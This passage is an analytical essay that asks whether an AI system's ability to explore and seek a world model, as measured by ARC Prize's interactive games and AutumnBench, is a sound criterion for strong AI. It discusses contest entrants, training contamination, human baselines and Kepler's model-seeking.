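Prompted exploration can still be real exploration. ARC Prize paid its human testers at least $115 a session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and nobody thinks the payment made their discoveries less intelligent. But a prompt spares the player from having to notice that its knowledge is incomplete. Noticing this was a large part of the difficulty for the doctors who recommended hormone therapy. Even AutumnBench's test of changed rules leaves out most of this difficulty, because the player knows that a change is coming.

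A criterion that required a system to explore unprompted would test its motives as well as its abilities. A system that investigates only when asked may be less curious than a child, but it isn't necessarily less able. The criterion could reasonably require that a system can find a model when it has a reason to look for one. High scores on these games are good evidence of that ability, though only for small worlds where the need to explore is obvious.

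### Simple explorers and people who cannot experiment

The ability to explore is too lax a criterion for strength if any successful search counts. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a contest on three hidden games from an early version of the benchmark. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 per cent with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71 per cent by recording each picture it saw and which action led from one to another. Blind Squirrel sought a model of a world nobody had described to it and used it to decide what to try next. It is still a weak system in List's sense, because it only searches such games.

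Requiring a human-level score would exclude Blind Squirrel, but the game worlds would still be small. ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't guaranteed in a harbour or a hospital.

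Practice could also reduce the need to explore. ARC Prize argues in its paper that developers' models had learned from a lot of material resembling its two older tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numerical code for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. ARC Prize made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to limit this problem. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style, and the model would meet fewer surprises.

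A pass mark at the human baseline would also be too demanding. About half of the people who complete a level need more actions than the median, and many people never complete it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, yet it scored only 7.8 per cent on the private games. If a system can do original mathematics, a low score on these games is hardly a reason to call it unintelligent.

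A more basic objection is that one can understand a world without experimenting on it. Kepler couldn't experiment on Mars, but he discovered the shape of its orbit from Tycho Brahe's observations. A system trained only on records might likewise understand a good deal, although records like the hospital's leave some questions open. But Kepler still sought a model, by trying one shape after another until an ellipse fitted the observations. A criterion that requires seeking can therefore allow a system to search for a model using existing evidence as well as new experiments.

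Requiring a strong AI to seek a model of the world would exclude a system that had learned an excellent model of a harbour's tides from records but could no longer revise it. That is reasonable if "strong" means able to cope with unfamiliar conditions, because the system couldn't update its model after engineers deepened the channel. But the requirement is a poor test of whether the system understands the tides as they are today.
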